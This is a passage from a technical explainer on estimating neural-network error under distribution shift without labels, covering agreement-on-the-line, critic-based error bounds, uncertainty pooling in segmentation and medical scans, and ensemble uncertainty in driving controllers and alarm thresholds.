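| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Image order | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

The calibration error was about three to four times the gap, so the limit is loose, but the calibration error and the gap rose together. The theorem concerns an average over many pairs of networks, so it does not explain why a single pair usually gave a good estimate, even though ensembles of only two networks had calibration errors above 0.42.

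### The equality under distribution shift

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality on PACS, a dataset with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Disagreement was often closer to error for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch. This was unexpected, since shared pretraining might have made the networks agree too much.

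An engineer with unlabelled sketches could not have known that the sketches were one of the exceptions. Kirsch and Gal make this objection more generally. The theorem assumes that the ensemble is calibrated on the images whose error rate is unknown, and checking this requires their labels. They also show that the conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. The disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's vote shares, and calibration means that such implied rates are correct.

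Anyone with labels can count the errors directly. If the true error rate is 30%, a random sample of 400 labelled images will usually give an estimate within 4.5 percentage points of it.

The engineer also can't assume that calibration on ordinary images carries over to other images. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. An engineer can therefore rely on the theorem least when disagreement is high, which is when a reliable estimate is most needed.

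Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper that needing labels to check calibration would defeat the purpose of the method, although they think calibration may be a safe assumption when there is no shift. According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang and colleagues added this caveat after seeing a preprint of the critique.

The objection weakens the explanation for why disagreement tracks error more than it weakens the evidence that it does. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset, even as calibration got worse. If an engineer could find the line relating the two without labels, disagreement would be useful for estimating error even where they are not equal.

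### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images without labelling them. Networks' accuracy on shifted images often follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on ordinary ones, as Abe and colleagues also found. Fitting that line directly requires labelled shifted images, but measuring agreement, the share of images on which two networks predict the same class, requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow nearly the same one, so agreement can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

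The lines are straight only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The simpler version of the method has five steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ordinary images.
2. Measure each pair's agreement on ordinary images and on the new, unlabelled ones.
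3. Apply the probit transform and fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary agreement) + b.
4. Check that the pairs lie close to the line, and distrust the estimate if they do not.
5. Put each network's ordinary accuracy into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on the new images.

For the synthetic fog in CIFAR-10-C, the agreement line had a slope a of 0.870 and an offset b of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images has a probit of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.19, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line through the true accuracies, with a slope of 0.834 and an offset of −0.228, gives 87.4%.

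A second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new images. For every pair,

average Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ordinary agreement)]

Every term on the right-hand side is known. One pair gives only the average of two networks' values, but three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for each network's value. If the averages are 1.1 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C, the individual values are 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C. These correspond to accuracies of 88%, 84% and 79%.

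Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with four existing methods, two of which are in the table below. One uses plain agreement as its estimate of accuracy. The other, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled ordinary images to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new images as the share that fall below the same threshold. The table gives each method's average estimation error in percentage points. The R² of the agreement line is 1 if all pairs lie exactly on it.

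| New images | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
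| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Estimates from plain agreement were off by 3.5 to 9 points, so disagreement did not closely match error in this mixed collection of networks. Fitting the line removed more than half of the estimation error on four of the first five datasets, but only about a quarter on CIFAR-10.2. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. ALine-D was off by about 5 points there, but the engineer would have seen from the low R² that the estimate was unreliable.

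However, the estimates can be inaccurate even when R² is high. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line fitted almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.839 while the accuracy line's was 0.768, a mismatch that can't be detected without labels. The estimates were off by nearly 4 points.

No theory explains why the two lines should match. They matched for neural networks of many designs, but not for other classifiers such as random forests. The match could fail when networks share mistakes. If every network classifies vans on motorways as trucks, a batch full of such vans could raise agreement and lower accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also warns that agreement can rise when predictions are consistently wrong. Its method, FRAP, combines the network's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The foundation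 model helps with shared mistakes only if it does not make them too. FRAP generally gave better estimates than the methods it was compared with.

ALine-D needs at least three networks, but they can be versions of a single network saved during one training run. Using such versions, Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

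### Fine-tuned foundation models

Copies fine-tuned from one foundation model may be too similar for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that they vary enough only if their new last layers start from different random weights. In its tests with a frozen CLIP model, agreement also followed a straight line when the copies differed only in image order or training subset, but that line did not match the line for accuracy.

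Those copies agreed nearly as often on shifted images as on ordinary ones. The accuracy estimated from the line therefore hardly falls under shift, which is too optimistic. On CIFAR-10-C, the estimates were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random last layers, 37.0% with different image orders and 35.9% with different subsets. For a true accuracy of 60%, those errors are about 9, 22 and 22 percentage points. Even the smallest is much larger than the error for networks trained from scratch.

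Combining different foundation models is another way to get variety. This worked for language models but is riskier for vision, because vision models pretrained on different image collections can have the same accuracy on ordinary images but different accuracy under shift. In that case, no single line relates the two accuracies for all the models.

### A wider test of the estimates

Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels were first tested on a few datasets, many of them with synthetic corruptions. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets (27 of images and two of text), using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is negative if the method tends to rank worse models higher.

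The agreement method, which uses agreement-on-the-line, exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. The confidence threshold did so on 19. The table shows some of the agreement method's best and worst results:

| New images | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| RxRx1 (cells from new laboratory batches) | 0.979 | 0.983 |
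| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and toys) | 0.926 | 0.742 |
| ImageNet-A (images a strong model got wrong) | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | −0.637 | 0.296 |

In the dispute over calibration, Yu and colleagues conclude from the results on RxRx1 and ImageNet-R that agreement does not necessarily need calibration to be effective. The models' calibration error was much higher on both datasets than on ordinary ImageNet images. It was higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1.

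This is consistent with the theorem, because calibration is enough to make disagreement equal error, but disagreement can be useful without it. A rank correlation also doesn't test the equality, since the ranking would still be perfect if every estimate were 20 points too high. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, plain agreement missed the true accuracy on RxRx1 by 8.7 points on average, while ALine-D, which also estimates accuracy from agreement, missed it by 0.3. Agreement can therefore be informative even where it doesn't equal accuracy.

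CelebA is an example of a shared mistake. Most blond people in its training photographs are women, so networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. All ten methods did badly on this group, and none exceeded 0.7. For comparison, Yu and colleagues estimated accuracy separately for each class of PACS, where the subgroups have no strong misleading association. Agreement then had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92, which suggests that the misleading association caused the poor results on CelebA.

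An engineer who deployed the top-ranked model on Camelyon17 would probably have chosen one of the worse models. With the check in step 4 of agreement-on-the-line, the engineer would have known not to use the ranking, but the check doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

### A bound from a network trained to disagree

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) estimates an upper limit on the error rate. For a safety decision, knowing that the error rate is probably no higher than 35% may be more useful than a best guess of 20% that could be far too low. To estimate the limit, Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to disagree with the first as much as possible, rather than relying on networks to disagree by chance.

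Let h be the network under test. For any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = disagreement of h and g on new images − their disagreement on ordinary images

If g always gave the true label, its disagreement with h would be h's error, and so

error on new images = error on ordinary images + Δ(h, truth)

The true labels of the new images are unknown, so the critic takes their place. Its training rewards it for agreeing with h on ordinary images and disagreeing with h on new ones. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's, then with probability 1 − δ

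error on new images ≤ error on ordinary images + Δ(h, critic) + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

where n is the number of ordinary images and m the number of new ones. The last term allows for chance variation in the samples.

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of clear-day images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of clear-day images and 28% of foggy ones. The discrepancy is 0.25. With 5,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.048, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.048, or about 35%. With only 68 foggy images, the sampling term would be 0.19 and the bound 49%.

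The bound depends on how flexible the critic is. A critic that could produce any answers could agree with h on every clear-day image and disagree on every foggy one, giving a useless bound of 100% or more. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore limit the critic to a linear layer on top of h's features or logits. A critic that is too limited, however, may disagree with h less than the true labels do. They argue that a linear critic is enough because it is trained to maximise h's apparent error, whereas the true labels were not chosen to do so. Earlier work also suggests that a linear layer on such features can often classify shifted images well. The assumption is plausible but, like calibration, cannot be fully checked without labels.

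They tested the bound on 11 vision datasets. In the table, coverage is the share of shifts for which the true error was no higher than the estimate. The last two columns are for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which use unlabelled new images in training to make the features of those images similar to those of ordinary images.

| Method | Average miss | Coverage | Average miss, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
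|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 10.8 points | 2% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% | 9.4 points | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 6.4 points | 42% |

A method whose estimates were too high as often as too low would have a coverage of 50%. The confidence methods had coverage well below that, so they usually underestimated the error. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the underestimation got worse as the true error rose. The critic underestimated the error much less often, but its estimates were further off on average.

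They had expected domain-adversarial training to cause trouble. If foggy and clear images have nearly the same features, a linear critic cannot agree with h on one group and disagree on the other, so its discrepancy will be small. But h can still misclassify foggy images, because training may have matched the features of foggy cars to those of clear trucks. Coverage with the logits fell to 75%, although the more cautious version based on features still held for every shift.

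The bound can also be too loose when some of the new images resemble the old ones. If a third of the "foggy" batch shows clear roads, the critic's training rewards it for agreeing with h on clear roads in the old set and for disagreeing on clear roads in the new one. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this conflict by training another classifier to tell old images from new ones. It weights each new image by the probability that this classifier assigns to "new", so clear roads count for less when the critic learns to disagree. In the paper's experiments, this gave tighter bounds that remained reliable.

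Mishra and Liu's method also assumes that h makes no more mistakes on the new images that resemble old ones than on the old images. This assumption could fail if the meaning of a label changes. For example, pickups might count as trucks in the training data but as cars in the country where the network is now used. The pickups would look the same, but h would label them wrongly.

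## Segmentation, object detection and driving

The disagreement scores described so far mostly assume one answer per image, but a driving system needs more. A segmentation network outputs class probabilities for every pixel, an object detector outputs a list of boxes with a class for each, and a distance estimator outputs a number. Members of an ensemble can disagree about any of these. Engineers have to work out which outputs to compare and then reduce many local scores to something a warning system or controller can use.

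### Matching boxes and masks

Pixels are easy to compare across ensemble members because each one has the same position in every member's output. Boxes are harder to compare because they come in lists that vary in length and order, so the third box may be a truck in one member's list and a cyclist in another's.

Engineers usually decide whether two boxes show the same object by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one ensemble member draws a box of 100 by 60 pixels around a truck, and another draws the same box 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 4,800 pixels and cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. A simple matching program takes the boxes one at a time, adding each to an existing group if their IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5 and otherwise starting a new group. It can then average the class probabilities within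 each group and compute the variance of the box's position and size.

Small objects make the threshold hard to choose. A sideways shift of five pixels leaves an IoU of 0.90 for the truck, but only 0.33 for a distant pedestrian ten pixels wide, so the program would count one pedestrian as two. A lower threshold might merge two people walking side by side. A useful score must also count the members that draw no box. If three of five members draw nearly identical boxes around a pedestrian and the other two draw none, the variance of the boxes is tiny even though the members disagree about whether anyone is there.

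Panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, also requires matching objects across predictions. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) uses a network that outputs a fixed number of candidate objects, each with class probabilities and a mask showing its location. It runs the network several times and matches each candidate to the one with the most similar mask in the previous run. The variation between runs comes from dropout, altered copies of the image and earlier video frames, not from separately trained networks.

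The study compared 39 set-ups, including a single run of the same network. The single run was often the best choice for finding images with poor panoptic segmentation. Repeated runs were more useful for calibration in semantic segmentation, which doesn't separate individual objects. Errors in matching objects between runs may explain part of the difference, because a wrong match looks like disagreement.

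### From pixel scores to an image score

An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million uncertainty scores, and the usual way to pool them is to average them. Two invented images show how this can go wrong. The first shows an empty road with an unidentified figure, whose 1,000 pixels score 0.9 while the rest score 0.02. The second shows a busy street that the network segments well. Its object boundaries, each five pixels wide, cover 50,000 pixels and score 0.5 because the exact edge of a car is often unclear. The rest again score 0.02.

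| Pooling rule | Road with unidentified figure | Busy street |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Highest average in any patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Average of pixels above 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average of the most uncertain 1% | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The plain average makes the busy street look twice as uncertain as the road with the figure. The patch rule reverses this, as long as no patch on the busy street contains more than one boundary.

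*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious faults in the last two rules. If the uncertainty of another 9,000 pixels in the road image rose from 0.02 to 0.4, the average of pixels above 0.3 would fall from 0.90 to 0.45, although the network had become more uncertain. The average of the most uncertain 1% of pixels depends on how much background the picture includes. Cropping out half of the road image while keeping the figure would raise that average from 0.11 to 0.20.

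Guarino and colleagues tested these and other rules on ten shifts in street scenes, crops, medical scans and microscope images. In six of the ten, the plain average detected shifted images about as well as guessing. It did well on malignant lung nodules, which were larger than the nodules in the training data. One of the best methods averaged within each predicted class first and left out the background, which gives a small region labelled "pedestrian" more influence on the score.

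A different rule was best at finding bad segmentations. It averages uncertainty over only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the network labelled foreground. These pixels often lie along object boundaries, where many segmentation errors occur. Boundary uncertainty can therefore help to reveal a badly drawn outline, although it can also obscure an unknown object. Most of these results use dropout, but Guarino and colleagues report similar trends with deep ensembles.

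One of their shifts was from video game images to photographs of real streets. In the game images, uncertainty was concentrated in a few places, such as the front of the camera car. In the photographs it was more spread out, and a measure of how sharply uncertainty followed edges separated the two sets well. The spatial pattern of uncertainty can therefore contain information that is lost in averaging.

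Pooling uncertainty by predicted region gives no score for an object the network misses completely, because there is no region to pool over. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical segmentation in CT and MRI scans, computes one score inside each predicted structure and another in a band around its boundary. It reports completely missed structures separately, as undetectable failures. A driving system that pooled uncertainty only over predicted pedestrians would likewise have no score for a pedestrian it had labelled as road.

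Object size also affects how researchers score the detectors. If every pixel counts equally, a large obstacle nearby outweighs several small ones further away. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore reports results for connected regions as well as for pixels.

### Brain tumours and other medical scans

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, tested whether networks disagree more when brain scans get worse. They trained three nnU-Nets from different random seeds on the same MRI scans and tested them on 271 other cases. They did not use their five-network cross-validation ensemble because four of its members had trained on those cases.

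They degraded the test scans with noise, blur, contrast changes and a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness across the scan), each at two or three settings. They then compared the disagreement of the three networks, measured as variance, with the uncertainty of a single network, measured as one minus its confidence.

Under the most severe bias field, the single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its calibration error rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096. Disagreement, measured as variance, rose by about 23% under that bias field and by about 31% under the most severe blur. Because variance is a squared quantity, it exaggerates the contrast. Measured as standard deviation, disagreement rose by about 11% and 14%, still more than twice the rise in the single network's uncertainty under the bias field.

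The AUROC for using disagreement to separate wrong voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) from right ones fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86. A score can therefore become more responsive to shift without getting better at locating errors.

The segmentations changed little. Under the severe bias field, the single network's Dice score (twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size) fell from 0.900 to 0.882. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore have flagged many scans that the network still segmented almost as well as before.

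Results on new patients suggest that real shifts can reduce accuracy more. On the official validation set, an ensemble of five networks had a Dice score of 0.875 for the whole tumour, compared with 0.925 for single networks in the internal tests. Scores for the two inner tumour regions were lower by 0.095 and 0.087. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. Many of the errors were small separate tumours that the ensemble missed, and Shet and colleagues could not test whether disagreement would have flagged those cases.

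Their pooling method may also be hard to reproduce in a hospital. They measured uncertainty in and around the tumour, using both the network's and the experts' outlines to define the area, but a new patient has no expert outline. If the area came from the network's outline alone, a tumour that the network missed might contribute nothing to the score.

An earlier study was less favourable to ensembles. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, compared a single network, 20 dropout passes, a deep ensemble of 20 and a method called cSGHMC. The last resembles a snapshot ensemble of 20 networks, with noise added during training. The score was predictive entropy:

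| Scans | Shift | Uncertainty on shifted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, MRI | Blur | High for dropout and cSGHMC, low for the ensemble and single network |
| Hippocampus, MRI | Rotation by 30 degrees | Highest for cSGHMC, very low for the ensemble |
| Kidneys, CT | Blank rectangles | Highest for cSGHMC, then the ensemble, then the single network, lowest for dropout |
| Abdominal organs | Trained on CT, tested on MRI | Low for all, slightly higher for the ensemble and cSGHMC |

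Dropout was less uncertain than a single network on the corrupted kidney scans, but it was among the most uncertain methods on the blurred hippocampus scans. The dropout rate may explain the difference, since it was 0.2 for the hippocampus and 0.05 for the kidneys, and Javanbakhat and colleagues found that lower rates made the dropout samples more alike. The ensemble's members also gave highly correlated outputs, despite their different random starts.

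The low ensemble uncertainty on blurred scans need not contradict the brain-tumour study. Shet and colleagues reported how much disagreement rose, whereas Javanbakhat and colleagues looked at the level of total uncertainty, and a score can rise by 31% and still be low. The networks and scans also differed, so neither study shows how ensembles respond to blur in general.

cSGHMC segmented ordinary abdominal scans less accurately than the deep ensemble, with a Dice score of 0.83 compared with 0.88. None of the four methods clearly flagged the change from CT to MRI, the most natural shift in the study.

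### Road users in rain, fog and snow

*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) tests classification and box location on the same driving images. The images are crops of road users, signs and traffic lights from photographs taken in US cities. Each crop has one main object, which avoids the matching problem but makes the test easier than full object detection.

Some of the shifted images were real: street scenes from Germany, Canadian scenes in mostly snowy weather, and corner cases such as concrete mixers or people sitting down. The rain and fog were filters applied to the original test images. The table compares a single ConvNeXt-Tiny network, an ensemble of five and 20 passes with dropout:

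| Test images | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | Class ECE, ensemble | Class ECE, dropout | Box ECE, ensemble | Box ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.299 | 0.171 |
| Germany | 96.5% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.344 | 0.182 |
| Corner cases | 89.5% | 91.3% | 85.4% | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.271 | 0.206 |
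| Real bad weather | 92.8% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.331 | 0.187 |
| Simulated light fog | 91.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.197 |
| Simulated light rain | 85.0% | 88.1% | 85.4% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.280 | 0.228 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.242 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.281 | 0.296 |

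(The three real sets have only two classes, against seven in the others, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.)

The ensemble was the most accurate classifier in every row, and its class probabilities were better calibrated than dropout's on all three real shifts and three of the four simulated ones. It usually located objects more accurately too, but dropout's bounding boxes had lower calibration error everywhere except in heavy rain.

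A plausible reason for the ensemble's poor box calibration is that its members did not predict their own noise, so its uncertainty was only the variance of their estimates. The deep-ensemble method for numerical outputs adds the members' predicted variances to that variance. Dropout also left out predicted variances, but its calibration error was lower.

Rankings from the simulated weather mostly held on the real images. However, the ensemble's uncertainty for bounding boxes looked better in simulated heavy rain, while dropout's was much better calibrated in real bad weather. The comparison is imperfect because the real images mostly showed snow, not rain or fog. The training set also included about 1,950 crops of snowy scenes but only 36 of foggy ones, so snow was less novel than fog.

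Smith and Ferrie give a stronger reason for caution. They trained segmentation networks on real street photographs and tested them on simulated ones, and vice versa. Absolute performance collapsed. The benefit of using repeated runs instead of one ranged from consistent double-digit percentage gains in detecting unknown objects to a loss of 100% in one case of panoptic calibration. Changing the dataset or the network design affected this benefit about as much as the shift between real and simulated images did. A ranking may therefore not carry over from one real dataset to another, or from simulation to reality.

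Earlier video frames did especially well at detecting unknown objects in that study, but the test gave them an advantage because the researchers had added the unknown object only to the current frame. On a real road, an object such as a moose may stay in view for several seconds and so appear in the earlier frames too.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier of cropped road objects with artificial outliers generated by a GAN. It scored each image by how closely its logits matched the average for the predicted class, which takes only one pass through the network. This method was among the best in every experiment, and the comparison included mutual information from 100 dropout passes. However, the unknown images came from ImageNet, so they were not the kind of unusual object that a car is most likely to encounter.

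### Watching a segmentation network at night

Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, used dropout to monitor a network that segments street scenes. They trained it only on daytime or clear-weather photographs and tested it on real photographs taken at night, at dawn, in rain and in snow. The network made five passes over each image with dropout switched on, and each pass cast one vote per pixel. If a class gets vᵢ of the n votes, the pixel's uncertainty is

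u = 1 − exp(largest vᵢ / n) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ / n)

where the sum includes only classes with at least one vote. The score is 0 if all five passes agree, 0.35 if they split four to one and 0.45 if they split three to two. A single dissenting vote therefore causes most of the rise. The image score is the average over all pixels.

The table gives the rank correlation between this score and the network's actual error:

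| Training images | Test images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.68 |
| Day | Night | 0.77 |
| Day | Dawn | 0.68 |
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 0.74 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 0.71 |
| Clear weather | Snow | 0.66 |

The score kept most of its ability to rank images by error under real shifts, and ranked them slightly better at night than by day. At night, large parts of the sky and the badly lit road became uncertain. Object edges were uncertain both by day and at night, so a scene could get a high score just because it contained many objects.

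Vogt and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that the score tends to underestimate the error, but rank correlations reflect only the order of the images and cannot show this. They compared the score with ordinary confidence only on rotated handwritten digits, where the score tracked the error better, so it is unclear how much the extra passes added for street scenes.

Five passes per frame may be too slow for a car, so another version runs one dropout pass on each of several consecutive frames. Movement in the scene then also raises the uncertainty score. At 30 frames per second, the score rose from 0.033 to 0.065 when the window grew from three frames to nine.

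### Braking and steering with uncertainty

Vogt and colleagues analysed recorded images and did not use their score to control a car. In *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024) connected an ensemble to a cruise controller in the driving simulator CARLA. Six networks of different designs estimated the distance to the car ahead from two camera images. Each network also predicted a variance, and the total variance combined the predicted variances with the disagreement between the six distance estimates.

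The controller plans three seconds ahead and revises its plan every half second. It tries to follow the chosen speed smoothly while staying at least 15 metres behind the other car. Uncertainty increases the distance it aims for:

expected distance ≥ 15 + zσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted distance, and z depends on the risk the engineers allow. For predictions one second ahead, they allowed a 20% chance of being too close, which gives z = 0.84. If σ is 2 metres, the expected distance must be at least 16.7 metres, and if σ is 5 metres, at least 19.2 metres. The car therefore keeps further back when the networks disagree.

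The allowed risk rises to 40% for two seconds ahead and 60% for three. At 60%, z is −0.25, so greater uncertainty reduces the required distance at that point in the plan, though frequent replanning limits the effect. The controller can also break the distance rule, incurring a penalty, when no plan satisfies it. The "probabilistic safety" that Li and colleagues describe is therefore weaker than it may sound.

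In 56 simulated tests, the car ahead drove at speeds recorded on German motorways. The controlled car started each test 5 metres behind it and travelling 5 metres per second faster. The controller restored a safe distance within four seconds.

Only one example tested distribution shift. The networks had trained on a black saloon car in clear midday weather, and in the test they followed a red fire engine through heavy rain at sunset. The variance rose and the car slowed below its set speed, as intended. The vehicle and the weather changed together, so the example can't show which of them the ensemble responded to. The tests also didn't include a controller that ignored the variance, so they don't show how much using the variance improved safety.

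An earlier physical test used a one-fifth-scale vehicle on an oval track. *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trained three steering networks, one for GPS data and one for each of two cameras. Each network computed its variance from ten dropout passes, and the network with the lowest variance steered.

They chose one network's command instead of averaging all three because averaging can be dangerous. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average command would steer straight into it. The cross-domain ensemble of Yeo and colleagues averages its members' outputs, but it estimates properties of a scene, where a value in between is less likely to be disastrous.

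Lee and colleagues injected false positions into the GPS data and grey bars into the camera images. These disturbances were artificial, but the vehicle really drove. With any one network steering alone, it crashed soon after the noise began in all ten trials. With all three available, it completed 51 laps without a crash. The table shows how often each network steered:

| Noise added to | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
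|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The vehicle relied much less on GPS when the GPS data were noisy. Noise in the left camera had a smaller effect, reducing that camera's share from 13.9% to 10.0%. It roughly doubled the camera network's uncertainty, whereas GPS noise raised the GPS network's uncertainty by orders of magnitude. The noise was intermittent, so a network could still steer safely between disturbances, and the GPS network did most of the steering anyway.

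The method needs at least one working sensor whose network has a lower variance than the networks of the faulty sensors. If a damaged camera's network gave wrong outputs with low variance, the vehicle would use that network to drive.

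## From a score to an alarm

Li and colleagues' cruise controller gradually increased its target distance as uncertainty rose. Many systems instead need a yes-or-no signal, for example to tell a driver to take over. To build one, engineers have to choose a set of normal data and a threshold, and decide whether to judge images singly or in groups and what the alarm should trigger.

### Setting the threshold

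To set the alarm threshold, engineers start with normal images that none of the networks trained on. Networks tend to agree more on their own training images, so a threshold based on those would be too low and would flag too many ordinary images. With video, it is safer to set aside whole drives than random frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The next step is to compute the warning score of every held-out image and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of normal images score above it. With 1,000 independent images, the true false-alarm rate can by chance be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

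Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a camera. At 10 frames a second, an hour of normal driving produces 36,000 frames, about 360 of which would raise false alarms. Reducing that to one an hour would require a threshold that only 1 normal frame in 36,000 crosses. Ten hours of normal video would contain only about ten such frames, too few to set the threshold precisely.

### When most alarms are false

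Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is shifted, and that the detector catches 95% of these at a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal frames | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without lowering the detection rate.

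Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. If p is the probability that a flagged frame really is dangerous, acting is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should trigger when p, the probability of danger, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. That ratio may apply when the alarm only slows the vehicle slightly or saves the frame for someone to label. Emergency braking on a motorway is itself dangerous, so it needs a higher threshold. If a needless stop were as bad as a missed danger, p would have to exceed 50%.

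### Windows of frames

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several high scores close together. Suppose the alarm goes off only if at least three of the ten frames in a one-second window exceed the threshold. If each normal frame had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, about 1 window in 9,000 would have three or more. An hour has 3,600 windows, so there would be about 0.4 false alarms an hour, instead of 360 if every high score set off the alarm. Even if fog gave each frame only a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 95% of foggy windows would still set off the alarm.

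But consecutive frames are not independent. An unusual lorry may stay in view for two seconds and raise the score of all 20 frames. The 360 high-scoring frames could come from 18 such episodes, each long enough to set off the alarm, which would mean at least 18 false alarms an hour.

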